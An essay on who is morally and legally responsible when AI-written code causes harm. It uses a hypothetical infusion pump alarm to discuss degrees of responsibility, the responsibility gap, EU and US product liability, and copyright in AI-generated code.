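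Software was the work of many hands long before AI. Separate teams write separate parts, the parts depend on other firms' programs, and a fault may turn out to be in the hardware. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds that there are "many things" too, such as a faulty sensor that does harm only in combination with certain software. Machine learning brings in the people who collected the data and those who trained the model. Other firms then build the model into their products, so a single component is itself the work of many hands. In the pump's case, the contributors include thousands of programmers who had never heard of the pump but whose public code the model learned from. Cooper and colleagues think tracing such harms is a technical problem that engineers can work on. To do this for AI-generated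 code, engineers would need records. A session log can show what the engineer asked for and which files the agent read, but not which training examples led to a particular line.

"Bugs" become a barrier when developers present errors as a natural hazard of programming that is nobody's fault. Better testing tools make fewer errors excusable, but machine learning has given developers a new excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, whose developers can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. The vendor of a coding agent could similarly say that any language model sometimes writes faulty code. This is a weak excuse for the pump's fault, because the smoothing routine the agent wrote is an ordinary program that delays the alarm in the same way whenever the same conditions recur. A test at low flow rates would have found the fault.

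People make the computer a scapegoat when they blame it and stop looking for anyone else. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing. Coding agents make the mistake more tempting because they describe their plans in the first person and many are listed as co-authors in the project's history. A co-author line is useful evidence of how the code was made, but it doesn't identify anyone who can answer for it. The manufacturer still chose to use the agent and to release its work.

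Ownership without liability means that firms claim strong property rights in software but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for the damage it does. Cooper and colleagues give the example of vendors that cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine their systems. They also describe a newer tactic, "the human user as scapegoat", in which a manufacturer blames an accident on misuse although its own instructions were unclear or misleading. A tool vendor might tell users to review everything the agent writes while advertising how much faster they will work. If the pump then fails, the vendor can cite the instruction in its defence, and the manufacturer can cite the advertisement.

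### How much one approval matters

One way to make the problem of many hands more precise is to measure how much the outcome depended on each person. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed such a measure. They start from the idea that an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. That test fails when a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, because no single voter made the difference and so nobody seems to have caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore also count an act as a cause if it would have been decisive after some changes to the other facts. (Further conditions exclude acts that only seem to matter.) The degree of responsibility is

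1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the person's own act becomes decisive. If the act isn't a cause at all, the degree is 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six winning voters would score 1.

The same calculation works for code review. Suppose three reviewers all approve a faulty patch (a small change to a program). If one objection is enough to block it, any of them could have stopped it alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the project requires two objections, one other reviewer would have had to object first, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. If it requires three, k is 2 and each scores 1/3.

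The rule also affects how many faults get through. As an illustration, suppose that each reviewer misses the fault one time in five, and wrongly objects to a sound patch one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Objections needed to block | Each reviewer's degree of responsibility when all approve | Chance that the faulty patch passes | Chance that a sound patch is blocked |
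|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 48.8% | 0.1% |

A manufacturer should probably accept the delays the first rule causes for a pump alarm, but probably not for the colour of a button. Few projects count objections, but many count approvals, which has the same effect. If three reviewers approve a patch that needs only one approval, keeping it out would have required all three to refuse, so each scores 1/3. Adding reviewers without requiring more approvals therefore makes each one less decisive, and makes it more likely that a careless or hurried one will let the patch in.

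This matters when an AI system also reviews code. If either a person's approval or the system's is enough, and both approve, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the project always requires the person's approval, that degree is 1. A firm that wants a named engineer to answer for a change should therefore require that engineer's approval. The figures in the table also assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If three people rely on the same AI summary of a patch, they may all miss the same fault, and the second and third approvals then add very little protection.

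Chockler and Halpern's measure seems to match how people judge responsibility in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado that used a game in which players counted triangles. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple test of whether one player's answer made the difference, and better than a model based on how far each player's count was from the correct number.

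However, a high degree of responsibility doesn't imply a high degree of guilt, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. A reviewer who approved the patch to sabotage the pump gets the same score as one who spent a day checking it. The scores also aren't shares of a fixed total, and under the strictest rule each of the three reviewers scores 1. American courts don't use the measure to divide damages, and they may make one wrongdoer pay for an entire loss that several people caused.

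Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame to account for what a person knew. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has a live bullet, though none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

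Suppose one objection is enough to block the pump patch. A reviewer who expects the others to approve and sees a 2% chance of a dangerous fault has a degree of blame of 0.02. If a competent reviewer would have tested low flow rates and put the chance at 90%, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.9. The formula does not determine which standard to apply. Most of the argument is then about what the reviewer should have known, and Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect.

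### The responsibility gap

So far, the problem has been that too many people are involved. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a deeper one. If a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its manufacturer and operator are in principle unable to predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

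*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes a responsibility gap, in which even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame, from the problem of many hands. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with.

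*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap comes down to one of two older problems, depending on how one thinks of an AI system's ability to act. Either it is the problem of many hands, or we must accept that a collective agent can be responsible even if no individual is. This is persuasive for most AI-generated code. In the case of the late alarm, people wrote a vague instruction, left out a test and approved the code. The argument is less persuasive if everyone took proper care and nobody could have foreseen the fault. If all seven people were blameless, their combined actions don't make any of them guilty, and calling them a collective doesn't show what the collective did wrong.

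The Cambridge chapter also disputes the gap, on different grounds. It argues that people can be to blame for harm even if they had no control when it happened. A driver with epilepsy who knows about the risk of a seizure, drives anyway and hits a cyclist during one is responsible, because the driver knowingly took that risk. People who use autonomous systems likewise know what kinds of accident can happen, or ought to find out, even if they can't predict a particular one. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain when the consequences are truly unforeseeable.

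Taking a known risk is a good basis for responsibility if the person had a real choice and a fair idea of the danger. The pump's manufacturer had both. An employee whose manager requires her to use the agent may have had neither, and blaming her could make her a moral crumple zone. The chapter's examples are a commander and the occupant of a self-driving car, who both decide for themselves whether to use the machine.

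Matthias's argument is also weaker for code than for a self-driving car. A car acts before anyone can review its decision, but a firm can read and test a coding agent's work and refuse to release it, even if nobody could have predicted what the agent would write. The gap reopens if the firm lets agents release their own changes without review, or if they produce more code than its staff can check. Even then, somebody chose that arrangement and could have foreseen the general danger.

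The chapter's last argument is that a gap would not necessarily matter. Blame helps to prevent further harm, but a programmer can often fix a system without anyone being punished. Blame also affirms the victim's worth, but people can do that in other ways, such as by holding a funeral. This argument overlooks the explanation that injured people commonly want. Coeckelbergh argues that responsibility is also owed to the people a decision affects, and that they can demand reasons for it. The pump patient could reasonably ask why nobody had tested the alarm at low flow rates. Even after repairing the pump, the manufacturer could explain this only if someone was answerable for the alarm software and had kept the records.

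### Taking responsibility in advance

Thompson's own solution is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Assigning blame for past mistakes in an organisation's design raises the problem of many hands again, since many people shaped the organisation and some have left. He therefore recommends naming particular people to watch for weaknesses in how the organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this, it is clear whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the accident itself.

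Such overseers need independence, so that nobody can pressure them, and knowledge, so that they cannot plead ignorance. Thompson admits that the two are hard to combine, because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. At the pump manufacturer, an overseer with enough time and authority might have noticed that the release manager never saw the contents of test reports. Thompson wants new offices with more precisely defined duties, so adding a line to the release manager's job description would not be enough.

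The philosopher Michael Davis applied a similar idea to engineers in his 2012 article *"Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces"*, where he rejected the claim that technology can make it impossible to hold them responsible. He thought that people who argue from many hands, individual ignorance or blind forces wrongly assume that the facts of a situation determine who is responsible. He argued that people can *take* responsibility, except in the purely causal sense, alone or by a group decision, and that engineers have explicitly done so for many of the consequences of their work.

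Davis had earlier used Challenger to argue that engineers keep this responsibility inside large organisations. When Robert Lund's superior told him to put on his management hat, Lund was still the vice-president for engineering, and the company relied on him for an engineer's judgement. Davis sees a profession's code of ethics as an agreement among its members that makes it easier for each engineer to refuse a dangerous request, because other engineers will refuse it too. He argues that someone who benefits from that agreement should not abandon it when a manager asks.

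This is a strong answer to the excuse that "the company decided", and it also applies to an engineer who approves an agent's work and then says "the AI wrote it". But it has two weaknesses when applied to AI-generated code. Many programmers have no licence and have never joined a profession with an enforceable code of conduct, so it is less clear what they have agreed to. An engineer can also sincerely take responsibility for code she has no time to understand, which gives the patient someone to ask but doesn't make the pump any safer.

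### Whether organisations can be responsible

A company can also be responsible, at least in law. It can sign contracts, pay damages and change how it works, and it usually has far more money than its employees. Whether it can be *morally* responsible is more controversial, because it has no mind apart from those of its members. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) write in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that most philosophers who discuss the question think institutions are moral agents. Porter and colleagues adopt a weak version of this view, in which an institution's moral agency comes down to that of its members. They deny moral agency to AI systems, which cannot choose to act differently.

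Thompson thinks the debate about corporate minds has little practical importance, since governments can fine or condemn an organisation whether or not it has a mind. He objects only to holding the organisation *alone* responsible, because its members are then all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. If the pump manufacturer pays a fine and nothing else happens, the test engineer who reported the fault is treated the same as the manager who never opened the report. A fine can still lead the firm's directors to spend more on testing, which no junior engineer could have ordered. It therefore seems better to hold both the firm and the individuals responsible.

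### A method for mapping responsibility

Porter and colleagues offer a way to keep these claims apart. They take the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and require the user to specify each part. The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. "Responsible" may refer to causation, to the duties of a role, to legal liability or to moral responsibility. The user then builds a diagram in stages:

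1. Choose the harm to explain, and draw the chain of events that led to it.
2. Add the people, institutions and AI systems that caused each event. A cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the event.
3. Add the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that belonged to each role.
4. Ask who may be legally liable, for example because they breached a duty and the breach caused the harm.
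5. Ask who had enough control and knowledge to be morally responsible, and which of them also fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care.

Porter and colleagues apply this to an invented collision at sea. A crewless ship loses its connection to the operator on shore and switches to autonomous control. Salt covers its poorly maintained cameras, the software fails to identify another vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator isn't morally responsible for failing to signal the ship to change course, because he couldn't have done so without a connection. He might be responsible for not warning the other crew, if he could have. The ship's owner could probably have had the cameras cleaned, and could have foreseen what might happen if they weren't.

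The third stage is especially useful for AI-generated work. Porter and colleagues say that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Suppose the pump manufacturer expects its reviewer to check every change the agent makes and also to approve 40 changes a day. Nobody could carry out that duty, so on the diagram part of the moral responsibility moves from the reviewer to the managers who set the target.

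The method provides no way to weigh one actor's responsibility against another's, so two people could draw the same diagram and still disagree about who deserves most of the blame. They would at least have to specify the act or omission they meant and the condition they thought the person had met. A firm can also draw the diagram before it releases anything, while it can still lower the reviewer's target or authorize the test engineer to hold a release.

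## How liability law assigns a loss that many people caused

A court has to decide who bears a loss, even when a diagram of responsibility leaves open how much blame each person deserves. It can often do this without finding one guilty person. Tort law, which covers harms that people can sue over without having a contract, has several rules that let a victim collect from someone who can pay. The parties who contributed to the harm can then argue among themselves about how to divide the cost.

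### Rules that don't require a single culprit

An employer must pay for harm that its staff carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if its directors did nothing wrong. The victim doesn't always have to identify the careless employee. In the English case *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a man who went into hospital with two stiff fingers had four stiff fingers after treatment. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable although he could not show which member of staff had made the mistake.

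This rule works well when several people in one firm contributed to a loss. But it still requires that a person was careless, and the law doesn't recognise a coding agent as an employee who can be careless. In the infusion pump case, the patient would have to find carelessness in the engineer's vague instruction, the reviewer's approval or the managers' decisions about testing.

A firm that hires an independent contractor usually doesn't have to pay for harm caused by the contractor's carelessness. Courts make exceptions for some duties, which they call non-delegable, and hold the firm liable even though the contractor did the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. The driver had no reason to suspect a problem, but the state's Supreme Court held her liable for the collision because she could not delegate the duty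 to keep her brakes in working order. She could try to recover the money from the mechanic.

When several separate parties are at fault, many legal systems make them jointly and severally liable. The victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that party can then claim contributions from the others. Suppose that a crane collapses and causes a passer-by a loss of $1 million, made up of $600,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $400,000 for pain. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the crane's designer, 30% on the building contractor and 10% on the inspector. The designer is insolvent and pays nothing. The outcome depends on the rule that the state has adopted:

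| Rule | Contractor pays | Inspector pays | Victim goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $300,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several: the inspector pays everything, then recovers the contractor's 30% | $300,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several: the other two divide the designer's share in proportion to their fault | $750,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Joint for bills and wages, separate for pain | $570,000 | $190,000 | $240,000 |

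California separates the two kinds of loss in this way. The figures in that row assume that the contractor and the inspector also divide the designer's share of the bills and wages. Some other states impose joint liability only on defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold, often 50%. That rule would not help this victim, because the only defendant above the threshold has no money.

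Joint liability can seem harsh on the inspector, which may have to pay seven times its share. The usual defence is that the accident would not have happened if the inspector had done its job, and that someone has to bear the risk that the designer can't pay. It seems better for a party that was partly at fault to bear that risk than a passer-by who wasn't. The rule also gives large firms a reason to check whether their suppliers could pay for a failure, which matters if a tool vendor is a start-up.

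Strict product liability goes further, because the victim has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer can spread the cost over everyone who buys the product and is better placed than the victim to find the defect. Because the dispute is about the product rather than people's conduct, it doesn't help the manufacturer to show that a competent reviewer missed the defect.

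### What the two accidents led to

Courts had little chance to apply these rules to Challenger or the Therac-25, because the main disputes ended in settlements. *Space Shuttle* (1988), a US General Accounting Office report, describes NASA's settlement with Morton Thiokol. The booster contract allowed NASA to cut Thiokol's fee by $10 million after a failure that killed people or destroyed a shuttle, but NASA would have had to show that the joint did not meet the contract's specifications. NASA also considered demanding that Thiokol replace the lost boosters, and perhaps the shuttle, at no cost to the government.

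Marshall's chief lawyer thought NASA could prove its case but expected Thiokol to fight it. Thiokol could say that the temperature requirements were ambiguous, or that NASA had launched outside them. NASA had accepted the joint's design and was already paying Thiokol to improve it when the accident happened. Thiokol might even claim that NASA had used economic pressure to get the recommendation to launch, since the two were negotiating another production contract at the time.

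NASA decided to negotiate, and in February 1987 Thiokol agreed to a "voluntary" fee reduction of $10 million, the same amount the contract allowed for a fatal failure. In return, NASA agreed not to reach a formal conclusion about whether Thiokol was responsible or liable. NASA officials told GAO that the agency had privately concluded that Thiokol was culpable and had maintained this throughout the talks, but the settlement did not require NASA to put that conclusion in the contract.

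The $10 million is a poor measure of what Thiokol lost. The new contract added so much work that Thiokol's maximum fee rose from $84.4 million to $86 million, even after the reduction. But Thiokol also did about $505 million of redesign and recovery work for which NASA covered the costs but paid no fee. The maximum fee for the other remaining work was about 11% of its cost. At that rate, Thiokol gave up around $55 million, though NASA would have said that a firm repairing its own defective joint had no right to a profit.

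Roger Boisjoly wanted a public finding of fault, and on the first anniversary of the accident he filed two suits against Thiokol for a total of $3 billion. He explained in *Accountability* that he wanted compensation for his ruined career and hoped to send a message to executives, because he thought there had been "zero accountability to date". One suit sought damages for himself and for the astronauts' deaths. The other used a law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf to recover money obtained by fraud.

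Judge David Winder dismissed both of Boisjoly's suits in September 1988. According to Deseret News, he held that Boisjoly had no standing to recover for the astronauts' deaths or for wasted taxes, because those losses were not his to claim. He also rejected the claim that Thiokol or NASA had recommended the launch knowing that Challenger would explode. He found that removing Boisjoly from an important position was "certainly not desirable behavior", but not outrageous enough to justify damages. The judge did not decide whether Thiokol had been negligent towards the crew, so Thiokol's spokesman exaggerated when he said that the ruling, if reported correctly, "vindicates us completely".

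Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-25 patient from Marietta, who had lost a breast and the use of an arm, sued the manufacturer, the hospital and the firm that serviced the machine. The parties settled out of court. A settlement also kept lawyers from questioning the machine's programmer under oath about his design.

A settlement can be the best result for a victim, who gets money sooner and avoids the risk of losing. But the public loses the findings that a trial might have produced, and other courts get no precedent. How much this matters depends on what other records exist. The Rogers Commission had already published the Challenger evidence, so NASA's settlement mainly left legal fault undecided. No comparable inquiry examined the Therac-25's manufacturer, and the lawsuits were one of the few ways to obtain sworn testimony. Leveson and Turner drew on that testimony in their account,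 so even a lawsuit that settles can add to public knowledge if it produces testimony first. They also point out that fear of liability makes firms reluctant to reveal the details of engineering mistakes.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, which settles a long disagreement among European lawyers. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). The 1985 directive still applies to older products.

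Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain the lawmakers' choices and help courts interpret the rules, confirm that a financial loss alone is not enough for a claim.

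Under the recitals, software is also a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but "the mere source code of software" is information, which is not a product. Code written by an AI agent is therefore outside the Directive while it sits in a repository, but is covered once a firm supplies it as part of a working program. An engineering design file that directly controls a machine, such as a 3D printer or a lathe, is also a product, but a drawing that a contractor reads and builds from probably isn't. Someone hurt by a badly designed walkway would therefore normally have to rely on national negligence rules.

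The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The recitals include providers of AI systems. A firm that makes a defective component is liable alongside the firm that built it into the final product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. None of them can use a contract to limit what they owe the victim.

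That definition covers even very small firms. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, describes building software tools in Austria with a coding agent. The tools that only Januschewsky uses create no such liability, but an email app that goes to outside testers in December 2026 might. Januschewsky argues that small software firms should worry more about this directive than about the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

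Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Posting code in a public repository doesn't make a volunteer liable. If a manufacturer builds that code into a product and sells it, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for any defects. The exemption can end if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for purposes such as advertising.

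### Evidence and presumptions

A victim usually knows much less about a product than its maker does, so the European Union's directive lets a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which may mean preparing a new document.

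The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but in some situations the court presumes part of this unless the defendant can disprove it:

- If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
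- If a defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that it did so in this case.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Under the recitals, a claimant in a case about an AI system also doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. This largely removes the advantage a defendant might gain from a product nobody can explain.

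Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. They can also usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product, but not if it came from software or an update under their control, or from their failure to provide a necessary safety update.

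The Directive's effect depends on national laws, and many countries are late. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had their laws in place, while another twelve of the 27 member states had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. By 4 December, Januschewsky could find no government bill before Austria's parliament. At least four countries therefore have a law in place, and others may have finished during the autumn.

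A delay matters to victims because an EU directive binds governments, and a person generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. Until a country passes its law, its courts must apply the existing rules, interpreting them in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows. The national laws may also differ once passed. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use weaker wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain there.

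The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about bringing it back. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The new product rules already give people injured by a defective AI product much of what the Socialists and Greens asked for, but they do little for people who suffer discrimination or lose money because of an AI system.

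### The American position

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and judges still decide case by case whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of the law defines a product as tangible property but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Judges tend to separate how a thing works from the ideas it contains. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

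A federal judge in Florida drew a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit by a mother whose son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design to go ahead, but not claims about the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning.

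California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that something else caused it or that other people share the fault. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

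A victim with only a financial loss faces another obstacle, the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' defective turbines for repair costs and lost income. The Supreme Court held that when a product damages only itself, the buyer must rely on its contract. Most states have some version of this rule. It seriously limits claims over software, because faulty code more often costs businesses money than injures anyone, and software licences commonly exclude most liability.

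The rule has exceptions. Delta Air Lines sued the security firm CrowdStrike after a faulty update in July 2024 disrupted thousands of its flights, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. Some states also allow claims for financial loss against accountants, architects and other professionals, which is one reason it matters whether programmers count as professionals.

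Ordinary negligence law asks whether a person took reasonable care, and industry custom doesn't decide the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner lost two barges in a storm after failing to provide working radios that would have received the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Doctors and other professionals usually face a different test, which compares them with competent members of their own profession. Courts have mostly declined to apply that test to programmers. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused to create a tort of "computer malpractice".

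Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, argued in *Software as a Profession* (2020) that courts should start judging software developers by the professional standard of care instead of the ordinary negligence standard. All complex software contains errors, so a lawyer can nearly always find something that a programmer could have done better. Judges who apply the ordinary standard must either treat almost any bug as negligence or find reasons to excuse nearly all of them. Choi thinks the professional standard suits work in which bad results are common even when people do it well. A court would ask what competent developers do, and wouldn't have to decide for itself how much testing is enough.

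The main objection is that software has few settled customs for a court to apply. Medicine has licences, long training and published standards of treatment, while software teams can work very differently even within one company. A standard based on custom could also lower the level of care. If most developers begin to approve agents' changes after a quick look, an engineer who does the same could say that she met the standard of her profession. Under the ordinary standard, as applied in *The T.J. Hooper*, a judge could find the whole profession careless. The ordinary standard seems safer for now for AI-generated code, where habits are new and firms save money by reviewing less.

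Choi's earlier *Crashworthy Code* (2019) offers an approach that depends less on custom. American courts expect carmakers to design for collisions, because carmakers know that some will happen. Choi suggested that makers of dangerous software should likewise have to limit the harm when their code fails. The hardware interlocks missing from the Therac-25 would have been a precaution of this kind.

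### Who would pay for the late alarm

Suppose the manufacturer sold the infusion pump in the EU after 8 December 2026, in a country that has passed its law, and the late alarm caused the patient a loss of €1 million. The patient would sue the manufacturer and very probably win. The public expects an especially high level of safety from life-sustaining devices, and an alarm that sounds several minutes late doesn't provide it. The manufacturer supplied the update itself, so it couldn't argue that the defect arose after the sale. It also couldn't argue that the defect was undiscoverable, because a test at low flow rates would have revealed it.

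The patient wouldn't need to prove that anyone was careless, or that an AI wrote the routine. Disclosing that an AI wrote it therefore makes little difference to whether the manufacturer must pay. If a test engineer had reported the late alarm, the report would make the claim easier to prove, and the court could order the manufacturer to produce it. But if the manufacturer never kept the agent's session log, the court couldn't order it to disclose one, and the patient couldn't automatically rely on the presumption that applies when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. Firms may therefore decide that it is safer to keep fewer records.

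If the hospital had bought the pump in 2024 and installed the update in 2027, the 1985 rules would probably apply unless the update counted as a substantial modification. A change that creates a new hazard may count as one, depending on the safety rules for medical devices.

The tool vendor would be harder to sue than the manufacturer. A coding agent is software, so it is a product, but the patient would have to show that the agent itself was defective, and one bad routine written in response to a vague instruction may not be enough. The patient could argue instead that the vendor made a defective component, the routine. The vendor would reply that the manufacturer developed the routine, using the agent as a tool. Even if a court disagreed, a component maker is not liable for a defect that is due to the product manufacturer's instructions. A claim against the model developer looks weaker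 still, because it is a step further removed. No court has yet applied the new rules to a case like this, so these are predictions.

The Directive doesn't make the engineer, the reviewer or the certifier liable. They might still be liable under national negligence law, as might the hospital if it had trained its nurses badly. But the hospital's mistakes wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. If a court put 10% of the fault on the hospital, the manufacturer would still have to pay the full €1 million and could then seek €100,000 from the hospital, if national law allowed it.

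An American patient would probably also recover from the manufacturer, though with more work. The pump is a physical product, so its software wouldn't prevent a product liability claim. In many states, the patient would need to show that a safer design was reasonably available, and the previous version of the alarm routine might be enough evidence. The patient could also claim negligence, and the manufacturer, as the employer, would be liable for any negligence by its engineer and reviewer. In California, the manufacturer couldn't defend itself by saying that the AI agent had acted autonomously. The patient's claims could also depend on how the pump reached the market. The Supreme Court has blocked many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most thorough review, but generally not claims over devices that the FDA cleared because they resembled an existing product. Most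 infusion pumps reach the market the second way.

If the American jury also found the hospital at fault, the state's rule for dividing losses would affect the patient's total only if the hospital or the manufacturer couldn't pay. If the late alarm had hurt nobody and the hospital had only spent money on replacement pumps, the economic loss rule would normally limit the hospital to claims under its contract with the manufacturer, and the EU's directive would give it no claim.

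In both systems, the manufacturer would probably pay first and then look for someone to share the cost. It could recover little from its own engineer, and few employers try. The tool vendor has more money, but how much the manufacturer could recover would depend largely on the terms it accepted when it signed up for the agent.

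## Who holds the property rights in AI-generated code and design

In its terms, the tool vendor probably also promised the pump's manufacturer ownership of whatever the agent wrote. But a vendor can transfer only rights that exist, and U.S. copyright may not cover the smoothing routine. In that case, the manufacturer would have to pay for the harm the routine did, while a competitor that obtained the code could copy it for free.

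### The human author

Copyright begins automatically when someone writes down something original. The first owner is the author, or the employer if an employee writes it as part of the job. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied in 2019 to register a picture, naming his AI system as its only author and himself as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused. According to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. That ended the case but did not make the ruling binding on courts in the rest of the country.

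Thaler had said that the machine made the picture on its own, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) addresses that question and concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors. As an example, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. Gemini left out the detailed woodwork that the prompt requested and added a human hand that the prompt hadn't asked for. The Office also compared the user to a client who commissions a work from an artist. Detailed directions don't make the client an author if the artist decides how to carry them out.

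Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the US Copyright Office that a person should count as the author of AI output if the instructions are detailed enough that the output reflects that person's own conception. The Authors Guild compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until a good number comes up. The Office took a position closer to the Guild's and concluded that revising a prompt many times does not change whether a person counts as the author.

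Jason Allen is challenging that view in a federal court in Colorado. He won an art prize with a picture he made in Midjourney, an image generator, using at least 624 prompts by his own count. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists his argument that using AI is like using a camera, and the Copyright Office's reply in January 2026 that Midjourney created the expression he claims. No ruling had been reported by June 2026. If Allen wins, a programmer who refined instructions over a long session would have a better claim to the resulting code.

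### Code that a person edits or selects

Copyright protects the way a program expresses an idea, but not the method it carries out. If an engineer tells an agent to average the last ten pressure readings and ignore any jump shorter than two seconds, her instruction is precise, but it describes a method. Adding more detail of the same kind probably wouldn't make her the author of the code, even if the agent followed every word. She would need to determine how the code was written or organised.

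On the Copyright Office's approach, her employer's position depends on what she did:

| What the engineer does | What her employer can probably claim |
|---|---|
| Describes the change and accepts the agent's code | Nothing in the new code |
| Asks for five versions and picks one | Nothing in the new code |
| Gives the agent a routine she wrote herself and asks for improvements | The parts of her routine that are still recognisable |
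| Rewrites much of the agent's code | Her own changes, if they involved creative choices |
| Selects many generated parts and arranges them into a program | The selection and arrangement, but not the parts |

Correcting one number in the alarm routine wouldn't be creative enough for copyright. But short routines often have little protection even when a person writes them, because there are only a few sensible ways to do the job. The manufacturer would lose more protection if an agent had written most of a large program. Treating the agent as an employee wouldn't help, because the Copyright Office considers AI systems incapable of producing "works made for hire".

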